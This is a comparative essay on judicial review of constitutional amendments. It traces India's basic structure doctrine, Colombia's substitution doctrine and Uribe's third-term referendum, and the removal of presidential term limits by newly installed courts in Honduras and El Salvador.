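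They then ask how badly the amendment damages the principle. In 2006 a five-judge bench explained that Parliament may rewrite an article as long as the principle behind it survives. In 1976 Parliament lengthened its own term from five years to six. Regular elections are surely part of democracy, and they can survive an extra year between votes, but not an amendment that lets Parliament extend its term whenever it likes. A judge has to draw a line somewhere between these two cases, and the Indian test gives little guidance on where.

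The court has also applied the doctrine to the Ninth Schedule. Otherwise, Parliament could easily evade it by adding an oppressive statute to the list. In 2007 Chief Justice Y. K. Sabharwal, writing for nine judges, considered laws that Parliament had added after 24 April 1973, the date of Kesavananda. The court held that judges may examine such a law's actual effect on fundamental rights and strike it down if it damages the basic structure.

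### A new Chief Justice and the election case

By custom the most senior judge became Chief Justice. On 26 April 1973, two days after Kesavananda, the government appointed A. N. Ray, who had dissented, over three more senior judges: Shelat, Hegde and Grover. All three had voted with the majority, and they resigned. A minister, Mohan Kumaramangalam, told Parliament that the government was entitled to consider a judge's outlook. Other judges could infer that ruling against the government might hurt their chances of promotion.

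The first real test came from Gandhi's own election. In June 1975 the Allahabad High Court found that she had broken election law in 1971. State officials had built platforms for her speeches and supplied power for the loudspeakers, and a government employee had worked on her campaign before his resignation took effect. The offences were fairly minor, and she had won by more than 111,000 votes, but the judge annulled her election and barred her from office for six years. Later that month the president, on her advice, declared an emergency, and the police began arresting opposition leaders.

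In August 1975, Parliament met with a number of its members in detention and passed two measures to protect Indira Gandhi's election, as the Supreme Court of India described in *Smt. Indira Nehru Gandhi v. Shri Raj Narain* (1975). The first, a statute, changed election law retrospectively so that what she had done was no longer an offence. The second, the 39th Amendment, declared her election valid whatever any court had decided and ordered the Supreme Court to decide the appeal accordingly.

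Of the five judges who heard the appeal, only Khanna had voted for the basic structure doctrine in 1973. Ray, Mathew, Beg and Chandrachud had dissented. Yet Mathew and Chandrachud joined Khanna in striking down the clause that validated the election. Ray also found the clause defective, because Parliament had decided a legal dispute without applying any law. But he denied that free and fair elections were part of the basic structure, and called the theory "an exercise in imponderables". Beg avoided the conflict by reading the clause as allowing the court to hear the appeal.

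The judges then unanimously upheld the statute, and Gandhi won. Ray insisted that the doctrine limits only amendments, and that testing ordinary laws against it would deprive legislatures of their power to make policy. The court also refused to consider whether the detention of members had invalidated Parliament's votes. The judges had preserved the doctrine without harming the prime minister, and Parliament had achieved by ordinary statute what it could not do by amendment.

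### The attempt to overrule Kesavananda

Three days after that ruling, Ray assembled thirteen judges to reconsider Kesavananda. Nani Palkhivala again argued against the government, as he had in 1973. He had also represented Gandhi in her election appeal until she declared the emergency. He objected that the court had received no proper request for a review, and that an emergency, with the press censored and the opposition in jail, was the worst time to hold one. On the third morning of the hearing, Ray dissolved the bench without giving reasons. By one account, none of the other twelve judges still supported him.

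The court was much less willing to defy the government over detainees. In April 1976 it held by four to one that they could not ask a court to release them while the emergency lasted, even if the police had no lawful ground for holding them. Khanna dissented. He was next in line to be Chief Justice in January 1977, but the government appointed Beg instead, and Khanna resigned.

Meanwhile Parliament tried to stop courts from reviewing its amendments. The 42nd Amendment of 1976 added two clauses to Article 368, one barring courts from questioning an amendment "on any ground" and the other providing that there was "no limitation whatever" on Parliament's power to amend. It also extended Article 31C to laws serving any of the directive principles, the constitution's long list of social and economic goals. Finally, it required two-thirds of a bench to agree before the Supreme Court could strike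 down a statute.

### Minerva Mills, 1980

Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost. The new Janata government repealed much of the 42nd Amendment, but it lacked the votes in the upper house to change Article 368, so the two clauses stayed. The upper house also rejected the government's proposal to require a referendum for any amendment affecting certain basic features.

The owners of a nationalised textile company challenged the two clauses in court. In the Supreme Court of India's *Minerva Mills Ltd. & Ors. Vs. Union of India & Ors* (1980), Chandrachud, by now Chief Justice, held that a body with limited power cannot use that power to give itself unlimited power. The limit on the amending power was itself part of the basic structure, which answers the two-step problem. He also struck down the ban on judicial review, because if no court could annul an amendment that destroyed the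 constitution, no court could annul ordinary laws made under such an amendment either, and fundamental rights would have no remedy. Legislatures elsewhere have since tried similar bans, with more success.

All five judges agreed on these two clauses, as the law minister told the Rajya Sabha (1980), the upper house, that August. They divided over the amendment to Article 31C. The majority found that legislatures could defend almost any law as serving some directive principle, so the amendment had in effect stopped the rights to equality and basic freedoms from limiting most legislation. Justice Bhagwati would have upheld the amendment.

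The majority could have saved Article 31C by reading it to cover only harmless laws. The judges refused, arguing that when Parliament amends the constitution, a court should at least take it at its word. The German dissenters of 1970 and 2004 would have welcomed that argument. The refusal helps explain why the Indian and German courts' records differ.

*The Constitution of India* still prints both clauses of the 42nd Amendment, with a footnote explaining that the Supreme Court has declared them invalid.

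### Did the doctrine survive on its own?

The best evidence that the doctrine itself had some effect comes from before the 1977 election. Two judges who had rejected it in 1973 applied it as settled law in 1975, against a prime minister who was jailing her opponents. Ray's attempt to overrule it failed even though he had chosen when to make it. And the government would probably not have banned courts from reviewing amendments if it had been confident that its own appointees would uphold them.

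But the judges had taken few risks. The election case left Gandhi in office, and when a ruling against her would have freed large numbers of prisoners, four of the five judges sided with the government. By the 1977 election, all seven members of the Kesavananda majority had retired, resigned or died. Had Congress won, Gandhi would have chosen the next Chief Justice and most of the new judges, and a case like Minerva Mills might have gone to a bench made up largely of her appointees. The voters mattered more than the doctrine here. The doctrine did remove two clauses that the Janata government could not, and that Congress could otherwise have used after it returned to power in January 1980.

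Gandhi came back with about two-thirds of the lower house and accepted the ruling. Her reasons are less clear, but she lacked the same majority in the upper house, and three years in opposition may have given her a better opinion of independent courts. These events depended on her earlier decision to call an election she could lose, which a more careful autocrat would not have made.

### The appointments commission, 2015

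After the government passed over senior judges in 1973 and 1977, the judiciary was determined to control its own membership. Under the constitution, the president, acting on the government's advice, appoints judges after consulting the Chief Justice. In 1981 the Supreme Court accepted that the government could make the final decision. In 1993 a nine-judge bench reversed this, holding that the Chief Justice's view, formed together with senior colleagues, should prevail. Since another ruling in 1998, the collegium, made up of the Chief Justice and the four next most senior judges, has chosen the Supreme Court's members. The government may send a name back once, but if the collegium repeats it, the government is supposed to make the appointment.

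In 2014 Parliament tried to replace the collegium with a National Judicial Appointments Commission. The 99th Amendment gave it six members: the Chief Justice, the two next most senior judges, the law minister, and two "eminent persons" chosen by the prime minister, the Chief Justice and the leader of the opposition. Under the accompanying statute, any two members could block a candidate. The amendment passed both houses with no votes against it, and more than half of the states ratified it. On 16 October 2015 the Supreme Court struck it down by four votes to one.

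The majority reasoned that judicial independence belongs to the basic structure, and that judges cannot be independent if politicians can control who joins them. The government is the country's largest litigant, and its law minister would have sat on the body choosing judges. With the support of just one of the eminent persons on that body, he could have vetoed everyone the judges proposed. The amendment did not define "eminent". The events of 1973 and 1977 made it easy for judges to see how a government might use these provisions.

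The collegium also prevents the simplest form of court packing, because a government that adds seats to the Supreme Court cannot choose the judges who fill them. Parliament sets the number of judges by ordinary law, and raised it in stages from eight in 1950 to thirty-four in 2019.

The argument against the ruling is that judges can be independent without choosing their own colleagues. In many democracies the government appoints judges and the courts still rule against it, and the Indian text of 1950 requires only that judges be consulted. Judges gave themselves the decisive voice in appointments in 1993, and in 2015 they ruled that Parliament and the states could not take it away, even with every party in agreement. The ruling illustrates the wider complaint that courts use such doctrines to enlarge their power. Justice Chelameswar, who dissented, thought the constitution required only that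 the government not have absolute control over appointments, and the commission did not give it that. He complained that the collegium worked in secret, and in 2016 he stopped attending its meetings in protest.

Both sides have a point, but the court had a narrower remedy. It could have struck down the two-member veto, or required that judges form a majority of the commission, and left the rest of the commission in place. Restoring the entire collegium system protected the court from capture by politicians but did nothing about favouritism among judges. The government also kept some influence, because it can delay the appointment of candidates it dislikes for months or years, and often has.

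### Since 2015

The court has used the doctrine sparingly since then. In 2021 it annulled most of an amendment on cooperative societies, but only because Parliament had not asked the states to ratify it. In 2022 it upheld, by three to two, an amendment that reserved a tenth of university places and government jobs for poorer people outside the groups that already had quotas. The dissenters thought that excluding poor people from the lower castes violated the principle of equality. In November 2024 two judges refused to remove the words "socialist" and "secular", which the 42nd Amendment had added to the preamble.

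Official criticism has become more open. In January 2023 Vice-President Jagdeep Dhankhar, who presided over the upper house, rejected Kesavananda and said that if judges could overrule Parliament on amendments, it would be hard to call India a democracy. Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, whose father had written the Minerva Mills judgment, replied within two weeks by comparing the doctrine to the North Star. That April the court put up a web page for the ruling's fiftieth anniversary, which officials told ThePrint was the Chief Justice's idea. In August Ranjan Gogoi, a former Chief Justice whom the government had nominated to the upper house after he retired, told the house that the doctrine's legal basis was debatable.

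Dhankhar raised the appointments ruling again in March 2025, after reports that firefighters had found burnt banknotes at the home of a Delhi judge, who denied that the money was his. Dhankhar resigned that July, citing his health. In November a new Chief Justice, Surya Kant, said the court would consider a lawyer's petition to revive the commission.

Two amendment bills could bring the next confrontation between Parliament and the courts. The first, from December 2024, would hold national and state elections at the same time, cutting short some state assemblies' terms. In December 2025 the lower house gave the committee studying it until the 2026 budget session to report. The second, from August 2025, would remove a prime minister, chief minister or other minister who spends thirty days in custody on a serious charge, even without a conviction. The opposition objects that national agencies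 could topple a state government by arresting its leader. Either bill would need opposition votes to pass and come before the courts, because the governing coalition won 293 of the 543 elected seats in the lower house in 2024, well short of the required two-thirds.

A government without those votes can still use ordinary legislation. In March 2023 the Supreme Court ordered that a panel including the Chief Justice should choose the members of the Election Commission until Parliament passed a law on appointments. In December Parliament passed one that replaced the Chief Justice with a minister, so the government now has two of the panel's three votes. In March 2024 the court declined to suspend the law while it heard challenges to it. Another bench confirmed that November that judges may not annul an ordinary law merely because it violates the basic structure; they must find a breach of a specific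 provision. Ray had made the same distinction in 1975, when the court allowed Gandhi to keep her seat.

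## Colombia: a court that stopped a popular president's third term

Colombia's 1991 constitution has no eternity clause, and Article 241 lets the Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional) review amendments only for procedural defects. It is also easy to amend. Congress must approve an amendment in two separate sessions, but even the second vote requires only a majority of each chamber's members, so a president with a solid coalition can change the constitution without winning over opponents. Álvaro Uribe, who took office in 2002, had such a coalition, but in 2010 the court stopped him from seeking a third term.

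### From procedure to content, 2003

Early in his presidency, Uribe persuaded Congress to call a referendum on a package of political and spending reforms. The Corte Constitucional reviews every law calling such a referendum before the vote. In *Sentencia C-551/03* (2003), the court reasoned that reviewing procedure must include checking whether the body that acted had the power to do so. A town council's vote to abolish the army, for example, would be void even if the council had followed every procedural rule.

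The judges then had to show that the amending power has limits. Under Article 374, the constitution "may be reformed" by Congress, a constituent assembly or the people in a referendum. Colombian authorities may do only what the law expressly permits, and the article does not mention replacing the constitution. The drafters could have allowed replacement, as Spain's did when they created a separate and much harder procedure for total revision. The court concluded that the amending power can be used to change any article but not to replace the constitution with a different one. Its examples of replacement were amendments that set up a dictatorship, a monarchy or a totalitarian state. This reasoning, known as the substitution doctrine, resembles Justice Khanna's reading of the word "amendment" in India.

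The judges' reading of "reformed" is less secure than they made it sound, because Article 374 lists a constituent assembly among the means of reform, and such assemblies often write new constitutions. The judges admitted that a flat ban on replacement could leave a people that wanted a new constitution with no legal way to adopt one. They declined to decide what limits apply to an assembly, and suggested that the constitution's more demanding procedure might allow a lawful replacement.

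Colombian judges had made a similar argument before. In 1978 the Supreme Court, which then handled constitutional cases, struck down an amendment that called a limited constituent assembly. Tommasini (2024), in *Judicial self-empowerment and unconstitutional constitutional amendments*, argues that the judges acted at a time when attacking the court would have been politically risky, because President Alfonso López was about to leave office and the race to succeed him was close. In the 1950s, under the dictator Gustavo Rojas, the same court had rejected every challenge to his amendments.

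The 2003 ruling was also cautious. The judges announced the doctrine but relied on narrower grounds to remove parts of the referendum, including a question that would have lengthened the terms of sitting local officials. They let most of the rest go to the voters.

### The substitution test

Any amendment contradicts the text it changes, so a contradiction cannot be enough to annul it. In the Corte Constitucional's *C-1200/03* (2003), the judges said they would ask only whether the amending body had exceeded its powers. They set out a full method in the re-election judgment of 2005, whose main points the Corte Constitucional's *C-303/10* (2010) restates. To annul an amendment, the judges must:

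1. Name the essential element at stake, trace it through several parts of the constitution, and explain why the constitution of 1991 would lose its identity without it.
2. Check that they have not simply taken one article and declared it untouchable, since the drafters chose not to write eternity clauses.
3. Show that the amendment replaces the element, and does not merely modify or weaken it.
4. Show that the new element is the opposite of the old one, or so different that the two could not belong to the same constitution.

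If the essential element is an elected legislature independent of the president, an amendment merging the two chambers of Congress would pass, because Colombia would still have such a legislature. An amendment that let the president dismiss Congress and legislate by decree would fail. If an amendment let the president appoint a fifth of the members, the judges would have to decide how much independence a legislature can lose before the essential element has been replaced, and the four steps do not settle that.

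### One re-election, 2005

The 1991 constitution limited presidents to a single term. In December 2004 Congress amended it to allow two terms, including consecutive ones, which obviously benefited Uribe, the sitting president. The Supreme Court later convicted a congresswoman of taking a bribe for a committee vote that had kept the amendment from failing, but by then Uribe was well into his second term.

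The court upheld re-election in October 2005, in an opinion written jointly by six of its nine judges. They accepted that checks on a president and voters' power to remove one are essential. But under the amendment, voters could still reject the president after four years, and the other branches kept their powers. The judges stressed that the amendment allowed only one re-election, which limited a president to eight years in total, and that it required a law guaranteeing fair treatment of the opposition. The Corte Constitucional's *C-1057/05* (2005) later described equality between the president and rival candidates as essential to the amendment's validity.

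The court did annul one passage, the first time it had used the doctrine to annul anything. Under that passage, the Council of State, Colombia's highest administrative court, would write the rules itself if Congress failed to pass the fair-campaign law in time or if the Constitutional Court struck the law down. The Constitutional Court found that this would temporarily replace part of the constitution by making an unelected court a legislature with no effective check on it.

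Critics reasonably objected to the court's decision to allow a second term. *Una mirada a la reforma constitucional que permitió la reelección presidencial* points out that the drafters of the 1991 constitution debated re-election at length and deliberately banned it. If the ban was part of the constitution's identity, the court had let Congress remove it. The judges answered that many democracies allow two terms, so adopting that rule does not create a different kind of constitution. That seems right, but they later had to explain why allowing a third term would do so.

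### A second re-election, 2010

Uribe won again in 2006 with 62 per cent of the vote. His supporters then gathered signatures for a referendum on another term, and in September 2009 Congress passed a law calling the referendum. On 26 February 2010 the court struck the law down by seven votes to two, with Jorge Pretelt and Mauricio González dissenting.

Much of the ruling concerned breaches of campaign-finance and legislative rules. According to the Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado No. 9* (2010), the promoters spent more than six times the legal limit, accepted individual donations of up to nearly thirty times the permitted size, and channelled the money through a private association. Congress began work on the bill without the certificate showing that the campaign had obeyed these limits. The House of Representatives met to debate it just after midnight, hours before the government published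 the decree calling the session.

Congress also changed the proposal. The citizens who signed it, 14.59 per cent of the electoral roll, had backed a text that would let Uribe return after sitting out a term. After the House had finished its debates, a Senate committee rewrote the text to allow an immediate third term. The judges held that Congress may not substantially change a citizens' proposal before putting it to the vote.

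These defects were enough to annul the law, but its promoters could have corrected them and started again. The judges therefore also ruled on the content, holding that a third consecutive term would replace essential parts of the constitution. They named the separation of powers with its checks and balances, alternation in office with fixed terms, equality, and the principle that laws should be general. The proposed text applied to anyone "elected" president for two terms, and Uribe was the only living Colombian who met that condition.

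The argument about checks and balances turned on appointments. The drafters of 1991 had planned for presidents who served four years, and had arranged the terms of other officials so that no president could choose all of them:

| Body or office | The president's part in choosing it | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank board (seven members) | Replaces two of the five full-time directors in each presidential term; the finance minister also sits | Four years, renewable |
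| Chief prosecutor | Sends three names to the Supreme Court, which elects one | Four years |
| Ombudsman | Sends three names to the House of Representatives, which elects one | Four years |
| Inspector general, who disciplines officials | Sends one of the three names from which the Senate elects | Four years |
| Constitutional Court (nine judges) | Sends the names for three of the nine seats to the Senate | Eight years, not renewable |

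A president can name two of the bank's five full-time directors in one term, four in two terms, and all five in three. Over three terms, he could also nominate three chief prosecutors in a row and begin filling the same Constitutional Court seats a second time, while his coalition in Congress would have had all three terms to choose from the other lists. The officials who are supposed to investigate or overrule the president would increasingly owe their jobs to him.

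The table also shows a weakness in the court's position. After two terms, the president's four directors and his finance minister already hold five of the seven votes on the bank's board, so much of the damage came from the amendment that the court had upheld in 2005. Twelve years differs from eight in degree, but the judges had to treat it as different in kind. They had some basis for this, because the 2005 ruling had relied on the limit of a single re-election.

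Another objection is that the people should have decided, since Uribe was still very popular when the court stopped the referendum before the vote. The judges replied, in line with the 2003 ruling, that voters in a referendum exercise a power the constitution gives them and so are bound by its limits. This referendum was also a poor example of the people speaking for themselves, because the sitting president's allies had financed it illegally and Congress had rewritten it.

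### How the judges got there

The Senate elects each judge from a list of three names. The president draws up the lists for three of the nine seats, the Supreme Court for another three, and the Council of State for the rest. The Senate had elected all nine of the judges sitting in February 2010 while Uribe was president, and seven of them had joined the court recently, according to Pulido Ortiz (2010). Someone who looked only at who was president when the judges were elected would have expected Uribe to win.

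The nomination lists help explain why Uribe lost. His allies in the Senate could choose the friendliest name on each list, but if the Supreme Court sent three independent lawyers, the senators had to elect one of them. The Supreme Court and the Council of State also choose their own members, so Uribe could not easily influence their lists. Of the three judges who came from his own lists, González, once his legal adviser, and Pretelt voted for the referendum, while María Victoria Calle voted against it. If Uribe had drawn up all nine lists and the judges had divided in the same proportion, he would have won six to three. A sample of three is weak evidence, but it suggests that dividing the power to nominate judges mattered at least as much as the doctrine.

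Like their German counterparts, the judges could not serve a second term. Packing the court would also have been difficult, because the constitution leaves the number of judges to a special kind of statute, which needs a majority of all the members of Congress and is reviewed by the Constitutional Court before it takes effect. Judges were still under pressure in these years, when the state intelligence agency was illegally spying on members of the Supreme Court.

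### Why Uribe complied

Uribe accepted the ruling the same evening. He had little time to do anything else, because the congressional election was just over two weeks away and the presidential election three months away. To defy the court, he would have needed electoral officials to organise the referendum it had annulled and then accept him as a candidate.

Uribe's coalition also had less reason to fight the ruling than he did. Several of its leading politicians wanted to be president and could run only if he did not. Juan Manuel Santos, his former defence minister, ran with his support and won easily that June. Uribe's allies thought they had kept power despite the ruling, until Santos broke with him. Tommasini found that Colombia's earlier Supreme Court did best when it ruled late in a president's term, with the succession open, and those conditions also held in 2010.

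The list of violations probably also helped, because a president can more easily attack judges for relying on an abstract theory of constitutional identity than for objecting to a campaign that spent six times the legal limit. In Honduras and El Salvador, by contrast, courts removed the limits on re-election.

In 2015 Congress abolished presidential re-election altogether and added that only a citizens' referendum or a constituent assembly could bring it back. Nothing expressly prevents Congress from amending that requirement, so a president's allies could try to restore re-election in two steps, first having Congress remove the requirement and then having it amend the constitution to allow re-election.

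### Judicial governance and the charge that the test is empty

The same 2015 package changed how Colombia runs its courts. Since 1991, a judicial council had managed budgets, staff and the lists of candidates for judgeships. The three high courts elected its administrative members. Many people considered the council slow and prone to favouritism. Congress replaced it with a nine-member governing council, which would consist of the presidents of the three high courts, one representative of lower-court judges, one representative of court employees, a professional manager, and three full-time experts chosen by the other members.

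In June 2016 the court annulled the main parts of this reform. It held that judicial self-government is part of the separation of powers and of judicial independence, and that the reform replaced it with an incompatible system. The judges thought a body of mostly part-time members, some representing the people it was meant to manage, could not govern the courts independently.

These are sensible objections to the design, but they do not seem to satisfy the fourth step of the test. The president had no seat on the new council and could not appoint any of its members, and five of the nine members would have been high court presidents or representatives of the courts' own staff. Congress had reorganized judicial self-government, perhaps badly. As in the Indian appointments ruling a year earlier, judges used a doctrine about the survival of the constitution to reject a reform of their own institutions.

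Other rulings raise the same doubt. In 2009 the court annulled an amendment that let temporary civil servants become permanent without a competitive examination, because it considered hiring by merit an essential element of the constitution. A Colombian might fairly wonder why the court rejected this change after allowing presidents to be re-elected. In 2021 it also annulled an amendment that allowed life sentences for people who rape or murder children.

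The legal scholar Cruz Rodríguez, in *Rigidez constitucional ¿flexible?*, describes the doctrine as malleable and says the court has used it both to prevent the concentration of power and to defend its own position. *Limits and methodological criteria for the substitution of the Constitution doctrine* examines whether the court's methods can limit its wide discretion. The judges must name an essential element and defend it in writing, which at least exposes weak reasoning, and they have let most amendments stand. But they choose how broadly to describe the element, and that choice often decides the case. Almost any reform passes if the element is "democracy", but Congress has little room to change the hiring rule if the element is "hiring by competitive examination".

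### The constituent assembly debate, 2024 to 2026

If Congress may not replace essential elements of the constitution, people who want large changes have a reason to seek a constituent assembly. In a 2017 debate recorded in the Gaceta del Congreso, Senator Claudia López argued that the court's rulings had blocked judicial reform through Congress and that it should be pursued through an assembly instead. Humberto Sierra Porto, who wrote the 2010 ruling against Uribe, told Semana in *¿Habrá constituyente tras el triunfo del Pacto Histórico en el Congreso?* that assemblies would remain a constant temptation as long as the court blocked important amendments. He thought a more modest version of the test would remove much of the demand for them.

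President Gustavo Petro, whose social reforms had stalled in Congress, began calling for a constituent assembly in March 2024. His main complaint was that his opponents would not let him govern, so the doctrine was only part of the background. In June 2025 his new justice minister, Eduardo Montealegre, who had drafted the 2003 ruling as a judge, said that the country needed a new constitution (Ministerio de Justicia, *Colombia necesita una nueva Constitución Política que permita muchas transformaciones sociales*, 2025).

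Opponents quoted that ruling against him. Asocapitales' *Análisis propuesta de ley de convocatoria* (2025), from the association of Colombia's capital cities, claimed that the court had barred every mechanism, including an assembly, from refounding the state. But the judges of 2003 had expressly left that question open and had hinted at the opposite answer. The doctrine therefore gives less protection against an assembly than its admirers hoped. Manuel José Cepeda, who presided over the court in 2005, warned that an assembly with unlimited powers could allow indefinite re-election, according to a column in El Espectador, *Con la constituyente, ¿hacia dónde nos pretenden llevar?*

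The stronger barrier is the number of votes required. Under Article 376, a majority of the members of both chambers must pass a law calling the assembly, and then a third of all registered voters must vote for it. With about 40 million registered voters, that is more than 13 million votes, compared with the 11.3 million that won Petro the presidency in 2022. The law must also state how voters will elect the assembly. Cepeda complained that the draft left those rules to a presidential decree, Infobae reported in *Exmagistrado Manuel José Cepeda propone endurecer requisitos para convocar una constituyente* (2026).

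The 2026 election stopped the plan before the court had to rule on it. On 4 June, 17 days before the presidential runoff, the promoters announced that they were no longer collecting signatures, according to MercoPress' *Petro drops constituent assembly bid 17 days before Colombia's presidential runoff* (2026). But El País' *Comité Promotor de la Constituyente aclaró que seguirá recolectando firmas* (2026) reported the same day that they would continue. Petro's candidate, Senator Iván Cepeda, lost to the conservative Abelardo de la Espriella, who took office in August.

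In November members of Congress from four parties, including Petro's own coalition, met to support an amendment requiring more than an ordinary majority of members to call an assembly, as Infobae reported in *Gustavo Petro criticó la idea de una Asamblea Nacional Constituyente* (2026). Petro called it a coup by the constituted powers against the constituent power. "Coup" is an exaggeration, since voters would still decide once Congress had called the vote. But he had reason to object, because in 2003 the court defended its limit on Congress partly by pointing out that the people could still use the more demanding procedure, and the amendment would make that procedure harder to start.

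## Honduras and El Salvador: unamendable term limits removed after the judges were replaced

In 2010, Colombia's judges had to infer that alternation in the presidency was essential to their constitution. The constitutions of Honduras (1982) and El Salvador (1983) explicitly prohibit amendments that affect it. In both countries, the legislature dismissed most or all of the judges who could enforce that prohibition, and their replacements allowed the president to run again. The ruling came just over two years after the dismissals in Honduras and four months after them in El Salvador.

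### How Honduras banned re-election

Article 239 of the Honduran constitution bars anyone who has been president from holding the office again. Article 374 forbids amending this ban or the provisions on the length of the presidential term, the form of government and the national territory. It also forbids amending Article 374 itself, which rules out repealing that article first and then amending the provisions it protects.

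Other rules punished people for even suggesting a change. Under Article 239, anyone who proposed reforming the ban or supported such a proposal lost public office at once and could not hold another for ten years. Article 42 took away the citizenship of people who promoted re-election. The Penal Code, as reprinted in *Sistema normativo, principios implícitos y fórmula del peso* (Chavarría Lara, 2018), threatened former presidents and their supporters with six to ten years in prison.

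These rules helped bring down a president in 2009. Manuel Zelaya wanted a referendum on calling a constituent assembly, and his opponents in both main parties argued that his real aim was a second term. The Supreme Court ordered his arrest, and soldiers flew him to Costa Rica. *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions* (Marsteintredet 2015) describes the ban as a legal pretext for removing him. The pretext worked because the army, Congress and the courts were all against him.

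### Four judges dismissed in one night

The Constitutional Chamber of Honduras's Supreme Court has five judges. In 2012 it annulled three laws that President Porfirio Lobo of the National Party wanted, including one creating self-governing "model cities" for investors. After the first ruling, Lobo announced a cut in the judiciary's budget. On 27 November four of the five judges voted against a law for purging the police, and Lobo asked publicly whether they sided with criminals or with honest people.

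A ruling of the chamber is final only if it is unanimous. Otherwise the case goes to the full Supreme Court, where the judges who already voted may not sit. Judge Óscar Chinchilla had dissented in the police case, so the court's other judges were due to decide it on 12 December.

Congress acted first, appointing a committee on 10 December to examine the judges' "administrative conduct". According to the Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos' *Caso Gutiérrez Navas y otros Vs. Honduras* (2023), the committee reported in the early hours of 12 December that the police ruling did not fit the government's security policy. Before morning Congress had dismissed the four judges by 97 votes to 31 and named their successors, while soldiers and police surrounded the building. The judges followed the proceedings on television because nobody had told them about them. They could not have voted in the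 police case anyway, so their dismissal served to punish them and to warn the colleagues who could vote.

The constitution let Congress approve or disapprove the judiciary's administrative conduct, but the four judges argued that Congress had taken away their administrative functions in 2011 and was really punishing them for a judgment. ConstitutionNet's *Honduras* adds that Congress had no power of impeachment at the time and later amended the constitution to give itself that power.

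The judges took their case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states under the American Convention on Human Rights. In November 2023 the court found that Congress had misused its power and ordered Honduras to pay compensation and change its law, according to the court's *Honduras Is Internationally Responsible for the Arbitrary Removal of Four Justices* (2024). Honduras had already admitted most of the violations. The ruling came nearly eleven years after Congress dismissed the judges, and their replacements had long since struck down the presidential term limit.

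### The 2015 ruling

Juan Orlando Hernández, who had presided over Congress during the dismissals, became president in January 2014. That December fifteen members of Congress, almost all from his party, asked the Constitutional Chamber to annul the rules against promoting re-election. In March 2015 Rafael Callejas, president from 1990 to 1994, asked the chamber to set aside the ban on re-election itself. The judges joined the two cases and granted both petitions on 22 April.

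They declared the article of the Penal Code unconstitutional. They could not easily say the same of the constitution, so they declared its articles "inapplicable", and gave several reasons:

- Punishing people for proposing a change to the constitution violates free speech.
- The ban restricts the rights to equality and to stand for office, which the constitution and human rights treaties protect.
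- A restriction on rights must be necessary. The ban had once served democracy, but Honduras had had stable alternation since 1982 and no longer needed it.
- A truth commission set up after Zelaya's removal had criticised the unamendable clauses for leaving no lawful way to replace the constitution.

The part of Article 374 that protected the ban no longer had anything to protect, so it ceased to apply. The judges left the rest of the article in force.

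The argument about speech is good. Taking away people's citizenship for proposing an amendment goes too far, but the judges could have annulled only those penalties. The right to argue for re-election does not imply a right to be re-elected. The claim about stability is much weaker, because soldiers had removed an elected president less than six years earlier in a dispute over this rule.

Landau and Sheppard (2015) argue in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits* that the decision's deeper fault was to overrule the constituent power itself. Courts usually justify annulling amendments as a defence of that power, but the judges used this justification against Article 239, whose core had been in the constitution from the start. The statute they cited as their authority let them review laws, treaties and constitutional reforms, and did not mention the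 original text.

The ruling also nearly failed on a procedural point. Fox News' *Almost 6 years after coup, Honduras high court voids ban* reported that one of the five judges, Elmer Lizardo of the opposition Liberal Party, reversed his vote later the same day. According to Landau and Sheppard, the others reportedly refused to let him dissent. His dissent would have sent the case to the full court, without any of the chamber's five judges, including those Congress had installed in 2012.

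Hernández won a second term in November 2017 by less than two percentage points. The disputed count led the head of the Organization of American States to call for a new election. A US court later convicted Hernández of drug trafficking and sentenced him to 45 years in prison, but President Donald Trump pardoned him on 1 December 2025. Mendoza (2026) wrote in *La herencia de JOH* that Hernández was due back in Honduras on 26 July 2026 and that some people were already suggesting he could run again.

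The ruling still stands. Zelaya's party had condemned it but did not get it reversed while governing from 2022 to January 2026 under his wife, Xiomara Castro. Mendoza notes that nobody has amended the constitution, so the text of Article 239 still bars former presidents from ever returning to office. A future Constitutional Chamber could restore the ban by overruling the judgment, though any politician who hopes for a second term has a reason to prefer that it does not.

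### El Salvador: a newspaper interview and a new chamber

El Salvador's constitution banned consecutive presidential terms in several articles. Before 2025, under Article 152, anyone who had been president for more than six months in "the immediately preceding period" could not run in the next election. Article 154 barred a president from staying even a day beyond the five-year term, and Article 88 obliges citizens to rebel if alternation in the presidency is violated. Article 248 forbids amending the articles on the form and system of government, the national territory, and alternation. In June 2014 the Constitutional Chamber read these rules strictly and held that a president must wait ten years after leaving office before running again.

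Nayib Bukele became president in 2019, and his party, New Ideas, won a large majority in the legislative election of February 2021. The new Legislative Assembly met on 1 May and dismissed all five judges of the chamber with 64 of 84 votes. It elected their replacements that night. The constitution lets two-thirds of the Assembly remove judges, but only for causes already defined by law. The majority complained that the chamber's rulings on pandemic measures had put the public at risk. Among other things, those rulings had stopped the government from detaining quarantine violators without a legal basis. *Presidential reelection and unconstitutional mutations in El Salvador* describes the dismissals as lacking a proper procedure.

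The old chamber declared its own dismissal unconstitutional within hours. It made no difference, because the police escorted the new judges into the building.

The new judges used a minor case they had inherited to rule on re-election. Nancy Díaz de Martínez had spoken in favour of Bukele's re-election in an interview with the newspaper El Mundo. At the time, Article 75 took away the political rights of anyone who promoted a president's re-election, and the constitutional lawyer Enrique Anaya had asked the chamber to apply it to her. The old chamber had agreed in February to hear the case.

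On 3 September 2021 the new chamber, the Sala de lo Constitucional de la Corte Suprema de Justicia, removed the term limit in *Pérdida de derechos de ciudadanía* (2021). The judges held that Anaya had offered only press reports as evidence, which they said was reason enough to close the case. They then reinterpreted the rules on re-election, although neither side's case required it.

The judges first distinguished a provision, the words on the page, from a norm, the meaning a judge gives those words. On this view, no text is clear until someone has interpreted it, and the chamber is the final interpreter. The judges then appealed to popular sovereignty. They argued that because the people's will changes, tying it to a text from decades ago is "an excessive restriction disguised as 'legal certainty'".

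This let them reinterpret "the immediately preceding period" in Article 152 to mean the term before the one in which the candidate is running. Bukele would register as a candidate during the 2019–2024 term, and he had been a mayor in the term before that, so the ban did not apply to him. Under this reading, a president can serve two five-year terms in a row if he steps aside six months before the second begins.

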